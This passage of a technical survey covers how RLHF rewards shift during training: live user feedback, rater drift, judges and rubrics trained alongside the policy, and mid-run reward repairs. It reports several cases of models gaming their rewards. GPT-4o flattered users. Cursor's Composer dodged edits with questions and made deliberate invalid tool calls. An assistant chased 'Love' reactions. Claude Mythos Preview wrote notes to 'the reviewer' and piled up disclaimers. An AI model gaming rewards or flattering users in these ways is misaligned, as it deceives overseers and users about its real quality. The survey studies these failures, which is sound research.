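An answer whose score has just fallen was probably overrated and may still be, so the correction lowers its score further. An answer whose score has risen gets a bonus. This assumes that the reward model is becoming more accurate. If labellers have started to reward a bad habit, the correction strengthens that habit.

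In a test of a version for pairwise comparisons, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers at each step and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. A separate language model then compared its answers to 817 questions with those of a policy trained without the correction. The policy trained with the correction won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. Its win rate excluding ties was 54.6%, a small advantage that chance could produce about 3% of the time. A version that computed the correction from the simulated rater's true preferences won 63.2%, so better estimates of the reward model's errors could make the method more useful.

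## Continuous preference collection and live user feedback

A team that retrains its reward model in separate rounds can inspect each version before using it. If labels arrive continuously, the reward may change after every batch, too often for anyone to check. In live products, users also choose when to react and what to react to, so the labels can change even when the quality of the answers has not.

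### How the policy affects its own reward

Raters compare answers from the current policy, their comparisons update the reward model, and the updated reward model changes the policy. As with retraining in rounds, the comparisons become less informative as the policy's answers grow more alike. Suppose the policy generates 90% of its answers in a chatty style and 10% in a plain one, and raters compare two random answers to each of 64 prompts. About 12 of the 64 pairs will contain both styles (2×0.9×0.1 = 18%). Once 99% of answers are chatty, only about one pair will contain both.

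*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* splits the effect of the policy's parameters θ on its objective J into two terms, where φ stands for the reward model's parameters:

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ/dθ)

The term ∂J/∂θ accounts for how the policy's answers score under the current reward model, and the product accounts for how those answers change later scores once they become training data. Ordinary training omits the product, which the correction described in the previous section is meant to estimate. The derivation assumes that the reward model reaches a single best fit between policy updates, which poorly describes a large network that changes after every batch.

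A reward model that trains on its own labels can also reinforce its own errors. *AERO* (2026) sends a pair of answers to a trusted labeller when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about the pair, and the ensemble labels the rest. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the trusted ones.

A deployed model can also affect its later training through the prompts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot for Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two models, training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised use per active user by 10.6%. But recent conversations also contain the model's own habits. In another experiment, the researchers removed emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis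 could not affect the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the researchers attribute to the policy imitating earlier turns of the conversation.

### Labels that arrive late

Suppose 80% of an assistant's tasks are short, and users rate the results within an hour, approving 90% of them. The other 20% are long, and users rate those results after a day, approving 60%. The overall approval rate is 84%, but an hour after launch it appears to be 90%. If a team compares a new model's early labels with an old model's complete ones, the new model will appear six points better even if the two models are identical. Comparing both models after the same waiting time removes this error.

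The feedback also depends on how long a user has to react before the reaction is counted as missing. One signal at Meta recorded whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes, so a user who came back after eleven minutes counted as having left.

Delayed feedback can also credit the wrong response within a conversation. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. Reward models trained on these reactions favoured verbose answers over clarifying questions. A policy trained against these models could learn to stop asking clarifying questions, even when the questions made the later answers good.

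### Raters and instructions that change

Raters often disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. If a rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability q each time, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8 and one label in five goes against that choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where annotators scored an identical exchange more than once. One annotator gave the same answer scores of 87 and 54. The paper attributes only one case, or 2%, to instability in a genuine preference, so a changed label is weak evidence of a changed opinion.

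Random inconsistency in raters' labels can hide real improvement in a reward model. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model on pairs labelled by one rater, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three raters agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

Changes that many raters share are worse, because collecting more labels does not average them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, model the recorded preference as an average over the raters' states s, such as rested or distressed:

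P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E_s[σ(r(x,y₁|s) − r(x,y₂|s))]

Suppose rested raters choose a thorough answer over a comforting one 60% of the time, and strained raters do so 40% of the time. If strained raters' share of the labels grows from 20% to 70%, the thorough answer's win rate falls from 56% to 46%, and a retrained reward model will rank the comforting answer higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test this hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from preference ranking.

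Changing the guidelines for raters can have the same effect as changing the raters. Meta's team kept its guidelines mostly constant and credits this for keeping its data compatible over time. The table shows the accuracy of four successive reward models on comparisons from four batches in late 2024. Each model was trained on all the data up to its date.

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
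|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model did poorly on batches newer than its training data, more likely because the conversations and kinds of answers were new than because raters had reversed their standards. The December model fitted all four batches about equally well, which would have been harder if the old and new labels had conflicted. On comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the model, the older reward models scored only 50–55% on later batches, close to guessing, so a frozen reward model would have been a poor guide for this product.

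A direct check for rater drift is to mix a fixed set of old comparisons into each week's work. The answers in that set never change, so a lasting shift in their win rates must come from the raters, the instructions or the labelling interface.

### Users who change, and users who stay silent

A product's users can change faster than its raters do. In a made-up example, a new model does worse at both of its uses, yet its overall thumbs-up rate rises by half because more people use it for role-play, which gets more thumbs-ups than the other use.

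| Use | Share of answers, old model | Thumbs-up rate, old model | Share of answers, new model | Thumbs-up rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 20% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Coding | 80% | 2% | 50% | 1.8% |
| All | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 5.4% |

Nie and colleagues saw a related problem in reward models trained on user reactions. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between use cases, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could predict reactions by recognising the use case and ignoring the answer's quality. A group-relative baseline would cancel a bonus shared by every answer to a prompt, but it would not supply the missing information about quality.

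Random assignment in an A/B test gives both models the same mix of users. It does not solve the problem of selective feedback. The share of answers that earn a positive reaction is roughly

P(user likes the answer) × P(user reacts, given that they like it)

and a policy can raise the second probability without raising the first.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict heart-shaped "Love" reactions to Meta's AI assistant. Users gave these to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. Initially, the reward model's average score for a version of the assistant closely tracked that version's Love reaction rate in live tests. The correlation was 0.95 across ten earlier versions, none of which had been trained to earn Love reactions.

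The researchers then added the score to a reward that already contained helpfulness and safety. With a weight of 0.1, Love reactions rose by 9.7% in an A/B test, and with a weight of 0.3 they rose by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Too much training on the Love score also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The high correlation among the earlier models could not have revealed this problem, because none of them had been trained to maximize the score. The rise in Love reactions also doesn't show that the answers improved, since the policy was trained to elicit those reactions.

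Comparing several signals can expose such a failure. For version 12 of the social chatbot, a reward model based on user conversations ranked the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7% of the time. On internal test conversations the figure was 43.7%, and in the live A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. It also uses predicted user reactions only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The 65% threshold is based on one failed version and a handful of successful ones, so another team would need to find its own.

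### A reward model that changes after every 64 prompts

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, tests continuous updating without delays, drifting raters or silent users. The policy is a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, stands in for the raters. The online algorithm works through the prompts in batches of 64:

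1. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt.
2. The simulated rater chooses between two of the sixteen.
3. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
4. The policy trains against the updated reward model, on the same prompts and on 64 new ones.

For an answer Y paired with another answer Y', the policy's update is

Δθ = (p − ½ + ε)·∇log π(Y|x) − β·∇KL(π_anchor ‖ π)

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose Y over Y', and the KL penalty adds up over the answer's tokens. The anchor is a moving average of the policy's own past parameters:

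θ_anchor ← η·θ_anchor + (1 − η)·θ

A moving anchor limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it drifts. If η were 0.99 and the policy moved steadily in one direction, the anchor would follow about 99 updates behind and would never stop the drift.

The paper calls the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. The algorithm trains on each pair in both orders. With p = 0.7 and no nudge, Y gets a signal of +0.2 and Y' gets −0.2. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.25 and −0.15, so the push towards the better answer is larger than the push away from the worse one.

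Without the nudge, earlier online algorithms improved for some number of batches and then collapsed. Two simpler remedies are going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, which gives up whatever the policy could have learned from later labels, and lowering the learning rate, which delays the collapse but slows learning. In the paper's comparison, both gave worse results than the nudge, which avoided the collapse at the original learning rate.

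The paper does not explain why such a small change works. Lowering a bad answer's probability may shift some of that probability to even worse answers, and the constant may weaken this effect. In theory, a constant should make no difference on average, because ∇log π averages to zero over random samples from the policy. But the algorithm trains mostly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen answers, which are not a random sample.

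The most efficient version also used 100 small networks to estimate the reward model's uncertainty, and chose the pair of answers whose predicted outcome varied most between networks for each comparison. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000. In the offline method, the policy before RLHF wrote all the answers for comparison, and the reward model then stayed fixed. The tenfold reduction in labels was measured, but it reflects the combined effect of continuous updating, the nudge and the choice of comparisons. The paper's thousandfold figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, which predict that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. A billion is 5,000 times the most labels the offline method used in the experiment.

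The simulated rater also judged the final policies, and its standards never changed. Real users would answer late, inconsistently or not at all, so the saving in a live product could be smaller.

### Did the moving reward cause the collapse?

The experiment does not show that updating the reward model caused the collapse. Freezing the reward model shortly before the collapse and continuing to train the policy would test this, but the paper reports no such run. The offline method used a fixed reward, but its reported win rate is for the best of the checkpoints saved every 160 updates, so it would not reveal a collapse late in training.

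Several usual explanations for problems after a reward change do not apply here. The algorithm has no critic that could become outdated, and it trains on fresh answers scored by the latest reward model. Shifting the reward model's zero point also has no effect, because p depends only on the difference between two scores.

The nudge prevented the collapse while the reward kept changing, so a moving reward alone was not enough to cause it. This suggests that the policy's update rule was the cause, but the nudge may instead make the policy more tolerant of a moving reward. Ordinary overoptimisation could also explain the collapse, since it can happen with a fixed reward, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* describes collapse as common in RLHF.

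### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, converts their responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new checkpoint if they show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. Users typically respond to an edit within an hour, so most of the training data comes from the model being updated.

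An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The changes all go in the desired direction, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The measure of remaining edits also counts only edits the model makes, so a model that avoids risky edits will score higher even if it completes less of the work.

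Composer learned to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a clarifying question instead. The model began to ask questions when it should have made edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. The post does not include the new formula.

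An earlier fault came from Cursor's data pipeline, which discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Discarding these examples can encourage invalid calls without directly rewarding them, because when training lowers the probability of all other failed attempts, invalid calls gain part of the probability those attempts lose. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and scoring them as negative.

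Missing feedback pushed the models at Meta and Cursor in opposite directions. Users rarely reacted to clarifying questions, so Meta's thumbs-up data undervalued them. Cursor's reward overvalued them because asking one avoided a possible penalty. A team therefore has to check how its own pipeline treats an answer that gets no reaction.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to notice, because users who are trying to get work done will object. They also expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback. If a task takes eight hours and the model changes every five hours, the user will be judging a checkpoint that Cursor has already replaced. Cursor would then have to update the model less often or train on older data, and the post says older data makes learning harder and overoptimisation more likely.

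### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users do not always object to a model's faults, as OpenAI found when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

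The reward changed between releases. OpenAI says each update involves new post-training, and nothing in its account suggests that it altered the reward partway through a run. The case therefore shows what can happen when a team adds a term to the reward mix, but it is not evidence about outdated critics or old labels.

Shifting weight from the primary signal to user feedback can reverse which answer the reward favors, even if neither signal changes. Suppose an agreeable answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. With all the weight on the primary signal, the honest answer scores 1 point higher. With a weight of 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, the agreeable answer scores 0.2 points higher, because 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2.

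OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison that removed one change at a time. It says each change had looked beneficial individually.

The checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It began rolling the update back on April 28, three days after completing the release. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer-term signal should be harder to raise through flattery,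 but it also arrives later, when the model it measures may no longer be in use.

### Giving old preferences less weight

If preferences really have changed, a team can give old labels less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, DPO computes

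h = β·[log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]

and minimises −log σ(h), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Non-stationary DPO multiplies the loss for a comparison made at time t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a label loses half its weight in about 14 time steps.

In one experiment, the training data covered 100 time steps, with one reward model supplying the labels up to a certain step and another supplying the rest. The table shows how the weighting changes the balance between old and current labels.

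| Preferences change at step | Current labels' share of the data | Their share of the weight, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

The weighted version learns mostly from current labels even if the change comes late, when ordinary DPO learns mostly from outdated ones. Consistent with this, the weighted version's advantage in predicting current preferences grew as the change came later in tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and reached about 20% when most labels had reversed. In a test of gradual drift, where the labels moved from one country's survey opinions to another's, the weighted version was over 60% accurate, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. When preferences did not change, the two methods performed equally well.

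These tests favour the method in some ways. The drift was artificial and often much larger than a team would expect from its own raters. In another experiment, on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues set γ using the time of the change, which a team would rarely know. They also trained on a fixed dataset, so the policy never influenced the labels it learned from.

Discounting also makes the policy learn from noisier data. With γ = 0.95, the weighted labels are about as informative as 39 equally weighted time steps out of 100. Discounting also loses the benefit of pooling, which worked best in the repeated RLHF rounds. Old labels are worth keeping at full weight while the raters' standards stay constant, and re-rating a fixed set of comparisons can show whether those standards have changed.

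Discounting by age also applies regardless of why the labels changed. If a product gains many role-play users in a month, the newest labels will mostly be theirs, and the policy will shift towards their preferences even when it answers a programmer.

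## Judges and rubrics trained alongside the policy

Users react late and to only some answers, whereas a language-model judge can score every answer immediately, usually by following a rubric. Some teams train the judge, or the model that writes its rubrics, during the same run as the policy, so the reward can change at every step without new human labels. Several 2026 papers report better policies from this approach. Their results depend heavily on what ties the judge to outside evidence, and few of their experiments separate the benefit of updating a judge from that of starting with a better one.

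### Why fixed criteria wear out

A rubric can train a policy only if some answers to a prompt meet more of the rubric's criteria than others. As the policy improves, more of its answers meet them all. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from an untrained model with answers from step 120 of a run that used fixed rubrics. When a judge marked each requirement as met or unmet, the share of prompts whose answers all got the same score rose from 19% to 53%. When a judge gave graded scores instead, the share fell from 50% to 34%. Whether a fixed rubric stops distinguishing between answers therefore depends partly on how the judge turns its criteria into a score.

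The scoring method also affects which tricks earn a high score. The same paper scored 20 writing answers that contained invented authorities or similar made-up support. They averaged 0.96 on a checklist, 0.71 with graded scores and 0.42 with a method that subtracts points for flaws. Training on the checklist would therefore do little to discourage invented sources. In full training runs, the share of writing answers containing known tricks rose from 7.7% before training to 13.8% with one fixed rubric for all prompts and 14.7% with a fixed rubric for each prompt.

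### What can go wrong when the judge learns too

If the judge changes during training, scores from different steps aren't comparable. Suppose answers meet 8 of 10 equally weighted criteria on average, for a reward of 0.8. A hundred steps later the policy writes better answers, but the rubric has become stricter and they meet only 6 of 10, so the average reward falls to 0.6. If the judge becomes more lenient instead, the reward can rise without any improvement in the policy. A script that keeps the checkpoint with the highest reward may therefore pick the one with the most lenient judge. Rescoring a fixed set of answers with each version of the judge would reveal this.

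Criteria can also become arbitrary. Teams often reward a rubric writer for increasing the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose three of four answers to a medical question mention an important warning sign. A rubric that checks only for the warning gives scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A rubric that checks for an even number of sentences might split the answers two and two, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the rubric writer would get a higher reward for the meaningless criterion. Criteria can also be too hard. If no answer meets a criterion, the policy has as little to learn from it as if every answer did.

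A third risk, also seen in reward models that train on their own labels, is that the judge and policy can converge on the same mistake. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvoRubrics* that their method could amplify shared biases because the policy and the rubric writer start from the same model.

### Rewarding rubrics for separating answers

EvoRubrics updates the policy and the rubric writer at every step. Both use the same Qwen3 language model, with a separate small set of trainable weights for each role. For each medical question, a training step works as follows:

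1. The policy writes four answers, and the rubric writer produces four rubrics. Each rubric has 9 to 11 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points.
2. A separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer under every rubric.
3. Each answer earns its average score across the four rubrics.
4. Each rubric earns a reward with four equal parts: the spread of its scores, the variety of its criteria, its similarity to an expert-written rubric, and its usefulness for revision. To measure usefulness, the policy revises its answers with the new rubric, and the judge checks how much they improve under the expert-written one.
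5. GRPO updates both the policy and the rubric writer.

The comparisons with expert-written rubrics give the method outside evidence. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without these comparisons, which rewarded a rubric if revised answers scored higher under that same rubric. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model. Scores on the two medical tests are percentages of the available points, MT-Bench scores rate a first reply out of 10, and FollowBench scores are the percentage of instructions that the model followed completely.

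| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without expert rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without the expert rubrics, the method kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but the trained policy scored below the untrained model on the other three tests. Training on fixed expert rubrics had much the same effect, so updating the rubrics did not cause the losses on those tests. Only the anchored version improved on HealthBench without large losses elsewhere.

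Another ablation kept the model-written rubrics but froze the rubric writer. Its HealthBench score fell between those of the fixed expert rubrics and the full method, which suggests that both the model-written rubrics and updating their writer helped. But each result comes from a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both the training answers and the final answers, so the policy may partly have learned what this judge scores highly. The gain over fixed expert rubrics was also smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.3 compared with 38.3.

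*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that updates rubrics only when the current ones stop being informative. One 8-billion-parameter model acts as both policy and rubric writer, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge does all the scoring. The training loop uses no human labels.

In a policy step, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each of 64 prompts. RACE trains the policy on groups of answers with clearly different scores. If a group's scores are nearly equal, RACE checks whether the answers are nearly identical. If they are, it discards the group, because no rubric could usefully separate them. If the answers vary, it attributes the close scores to the rubric and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

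RACE switches to training the rubric writer once high, nearly equal scores have become common enough over recent steps. The model writes eight new rubrics for each stored pair, and each rubric's reward increases with the gap between the two scores, relative to the old gap. Policy training resumes when this reward stops improving. Policy phases lasted 27 steps on average in the first half of the run and 21 in the second.

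A weakness of this reward is that the old rubric decides which answer in a pair counts as better. If it ranks them wrongly, the new rubric is rewarded for repeating the mistake more decisively. The frozen judge limits this only to the extent that its own judgement is sound. The reward also keeps changing during policy phases, because the policy and the rubric writer share weights and every policy update changes both.

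RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. The best method with fixed rubrics averaged 71.1, and EvoLM, which alternates between 50-step phases, averaged 71.3. The tests have checkable answers, so a policy could not score well just by producing answers that a judge rates highly. However, Chen and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning them.

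The ablations suggest that timing matters. With fixed 50-step phases but the same sorting of groups, the average was 71.3. Aiming for phases of 10 policy steps and 5 rubric steps, instead of 25 and 12, gave 71.4, so more frequent switching did not help. Training the policy on every group, without discarding any, also lowered the average, to 70.8, so timing does not explain the whole gain.

About a quarter of RACE's groups were still uninformative because all their answers received identical scores. This share did not grow during training, whereas under fixed 50-step phases it reached 44% by step 1,000. In 95.5% of RACE's uninformative groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the criteria were usually too easy rather than too hard.

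### Testing a reward change before adopting it

EvoRS can change the criteria, the scoring method and the way scores combine into one reward. In an ordinary step, the policy writes four answers to each of 32 prompts, a frozen 27-billion-parameter model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.

Every five steps, GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several limited changes. The system then scores the same answers with the current reward and with each proposal. It rejects any proposal that causes errors, leaves too little spread between scores, or noticeably worsens a measure of reliability, such as the risk of reward hacking. It adopts the best remaining proposal, or keeps the current reward if none is better.

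At step 25 of one writing run, the designer found that the scores barely separated the answers and that some answers read like filled-in templates. The adopted change tightened three of the six criteria so that answers lost points for placeholder text and unsupported detail. The change was successful even though it raised the standard deviation of the scores on 48 recent answers only from 0.067 to 0.073.

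EvoRS uses no human ratings, so it relies on the frozen scorer and the designer's judgement. The final evaluation used three other models as judges, including GPT-5.6-Terra, which has the same developer as the designer. This is a more independent test than reusing the training judge, but all three could share the scorer's biases. The table gives the judges' average scores for a 4-billion-parameter policy.

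| Reward during training | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Starting rubric, never changed | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Final reward from an EvoRS run, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Only the criteria can change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| No option to reject an update | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

In role-play, training on EvoRS's final reward from the start scored about 5 points lower than EvoRS itself, which suggests that EvoRS does not work just by finding a better reward. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward has to evolve during training. One possible reason is that each change fixed a fault that this particular policy was exploiting, whereas a new policy could find others. Frequent changes may also leave a policy too little time to exploit any one version. The writing results add little support for their conclusion, since all the trained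 policies scored within 0.8 points of each other.

The policy trained with EvoRS used known tricks in 6.5% of its writing answers, less often than the untrained model did. Policies trained with two earlier methods that adapt only the criteria used them in 10.1% and 11.0% of answers. The designer never saw the list of tricks, so it could not have tuned the reward to remove them.

### Tying the judge to results it cannot change

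A judge is easier to anchor when the task has a checkable outcome. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for several connected facts. An attempt gets an outcome R of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one, and 0 otherwise. The outcome does not show which searches helped, so a rubric model writes three criteria for each action and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The action's reward, s_t, is the average of the three scores.

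ARCO updates both models on every batch. The policy learns from the sum of the rewards from each action onwards, compared with the batch average for actions at the same stage. The rubric model minimises

(Σ s_t − R)² + λ·KL(rubric model ‖ frozen copy)

The squared term penalizes any gap between the sum of the action scores and the outcome, which discourages leniency. If three actions in a failed attempt each score 0.3, they add up to 0.9 instead of 0, and the squared error is 0.81. The KL penalty keeps the wording of the rubric model's criteria close to that of a frozen copy, saved after the model had trained on criteria and scores generated by GPT-5.4. For the first few epochs, the policy trains on the outcome alone, which gives the rubric model time to adapt.

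The outcome determines the total score but not how it is divided among the actions. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 fit a successful attempt as well as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In practice, the score for the final answer predicted success much better than the scores for searches. A randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher final-answer score than a failed one 82–87% of the time, but a higher search score only 58–65% of the time, where chance is 50%.

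On the question set HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter policy got 42.8% of answers exactly right with ARCO. The best outcome-only method got 41.0%, and AgentPRM, which scores individual actions with a frozen model, got 38.6%. ARCO also led in the other five combinations of question set and model. But each test had 500 questions, so ARCO's 1.8-point lead over the outcome-only method on HotpotQA is nine questions. The researchers also used the test questions to choose each method's best checkpoint.

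This final evaluation used no judge, which is a strength. The comparison with AgentPRM is less useful because the two methods differ in much more than whether the scorer is frozen. Tian and colleagues did not test ARCO with its own rubric model frozen. The closest ablation fixed the text of the criteria while the scorer kept learning, and accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 38.0%. Tian and colleagues argue that without the KL penalty, the rubric model could write meaningless criteria that happened to produce convenient scores. They did not train a version without the penalty, so its effect on stability is unknown.

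*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen judge with an updated one more directly. The policy is itself a judge that reads two answers, writes a critique and picks the better answer. A guess is right half the time, so a correct choice is weak evidence that the critique is sound. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26% of correct choices came with a flawed critique.

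The researchers therefore reward good critiques as well as correct choices, but only some of their training data includes human critiques for comparison. A second model, MetaRM, fills the gap. At each step:

1. The policy writes critiques and makes its choices.
2. Where human critiques exist, GPT-5-mini measures how well the policy's main points match them.
3. MetaRM trains on these results.
4. The updated MetaRM scores the critiques that have no human counterpart.
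5. The policy trains on all the rewards.

Because MetaRM updates before the policy, it has already learned from some of the policy's latest critiques when it scores the rest. The updates reuse the same human critiques, so they need no new human work, unlike refitting a reward model to new comparisons.

A frozen MetaRM was at first about as accurate as the updated one but gradually got worse, while the updated one stayed accurate. The policy trained with the updated version also chose the better answer more often across several benchmarks, and did about as well as one trained with human critiques for all its data. The benchmarks use labelled preferences, so these results don't depend on MetaRM's judgments.

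The full method gives no credit for a critique if the choice is wrong. When the researchers removed this rule in an ablation, critique quality stopped improving late in training and sometimes declined. In a second ablation, they rewarded critiques only where human critiques existed and rewarded only the choice elsewhere. This did worse than ignoring critiques, which the paper attributes to conflicting rewards. A team that has human critiques for only part of its data should therefore avoid using a different reward for the rest.

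### When a fixed judge is enough

A frozen judge does not always get worse. A September 2026 study found no significant trend in a frozen judge's ranking of correct answers over 310 training steps. Training remained stable with a binary reward, but versions that used the judge's continuous score declined.

In that study, the form of the reward seems to have mattered more than how recently the judge was trained. If the judge ranked answers as well at the end as at the start, retraining it might not have prevented the decline. A continuous score can reward any small feature that the judge happens to score higher, and dividing by a group's standard deviation can magnify such differences. A binary reward changes only when such a difference moves an answer across the threshold. This explanation is plausible but untested. A drawback of binary rewards is that they leave more groups with identical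 scores.

MetaRM may have become outdated faster because its training data came entirely from the policy's early critiques. The number of training steps is not a reliable way to tell when a fixed rubric will stop working. The fixed medical rubric in the first section worked until about step 240, but in the role-play experiment, the policy was slightly worse after 120 steps with a fixed rubric than it was before.

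A team can decide whether to update the judge by checking a sample of recent answers against human ratings or another trusted source. If the judge ranks these answers as well as it ranked earlier ones, and scores within most groups of answers still differ usefully, the team has little reason to update it. If the ranking is sound but most answers get full marks, harder prompts or finer criteria may be enough. Training the judge makes most sense when it ranks new answers less accurately than before and the team has outside evidence to correct it.

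### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison between a frozen judge and an updated one should start both runs from the same policy and the same judge, as the MetaRM experiment did. Both runs should also use the same form of reward, because the frozen-critic study suggests that switching from a continuous to a binary reward can by itself determine whether training stays stable.

Updating rubrics during training can also add computing time. EvoRubrics took 60.5 hours for 500 steps, compared with 33.9 hours with fixed rubrics. On the writing task, EvoRS took 57% longer per step than training with its starting rubric unchanged. An updated judge should therefore have to outperform a fixed judge given the same computing time, which could be used for a larger judge or for averaging several scores for each answer.

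The final evaluation should use people, answer keys or a judge unrelated to those used in training, and should include several runs of each method. Testing the judge alone is not enough, because a judge that scores higher can still produce a worse policy. In the RACE paper, a conventional reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, a test of picking better answers, while RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. But the policy trained with the conventional model averaged 63.5 on the eight tests, almost 10 points below the policy trained with RACE.

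Another control experiment would help explain why updating the judge works. A team could save every version of the judge from one run, then train a new policy against the same versions at the same steps. If the new policy did as well as the original, a good sequence of judges would be enough, and later runs could reuse the saved versions without training a new judge. If it did worse, the judge would need to be updated in response to the faults of the policy it was scoring.

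## Reward repairs and configuration errors in running training jobs

An engineer who finds a fault in the reward partway through a run has to repair both the reward and whatever the policy has already learned from it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a case in which the company repaired both. A software update or a restarted job can also change the reward by accident, and the only sign may be an unexplained jump in a chart.

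### Three days of training undone

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training its language model Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some task prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes when the prompt didn't. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic went back three days to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments (the tasks and their graders) and resumed training.

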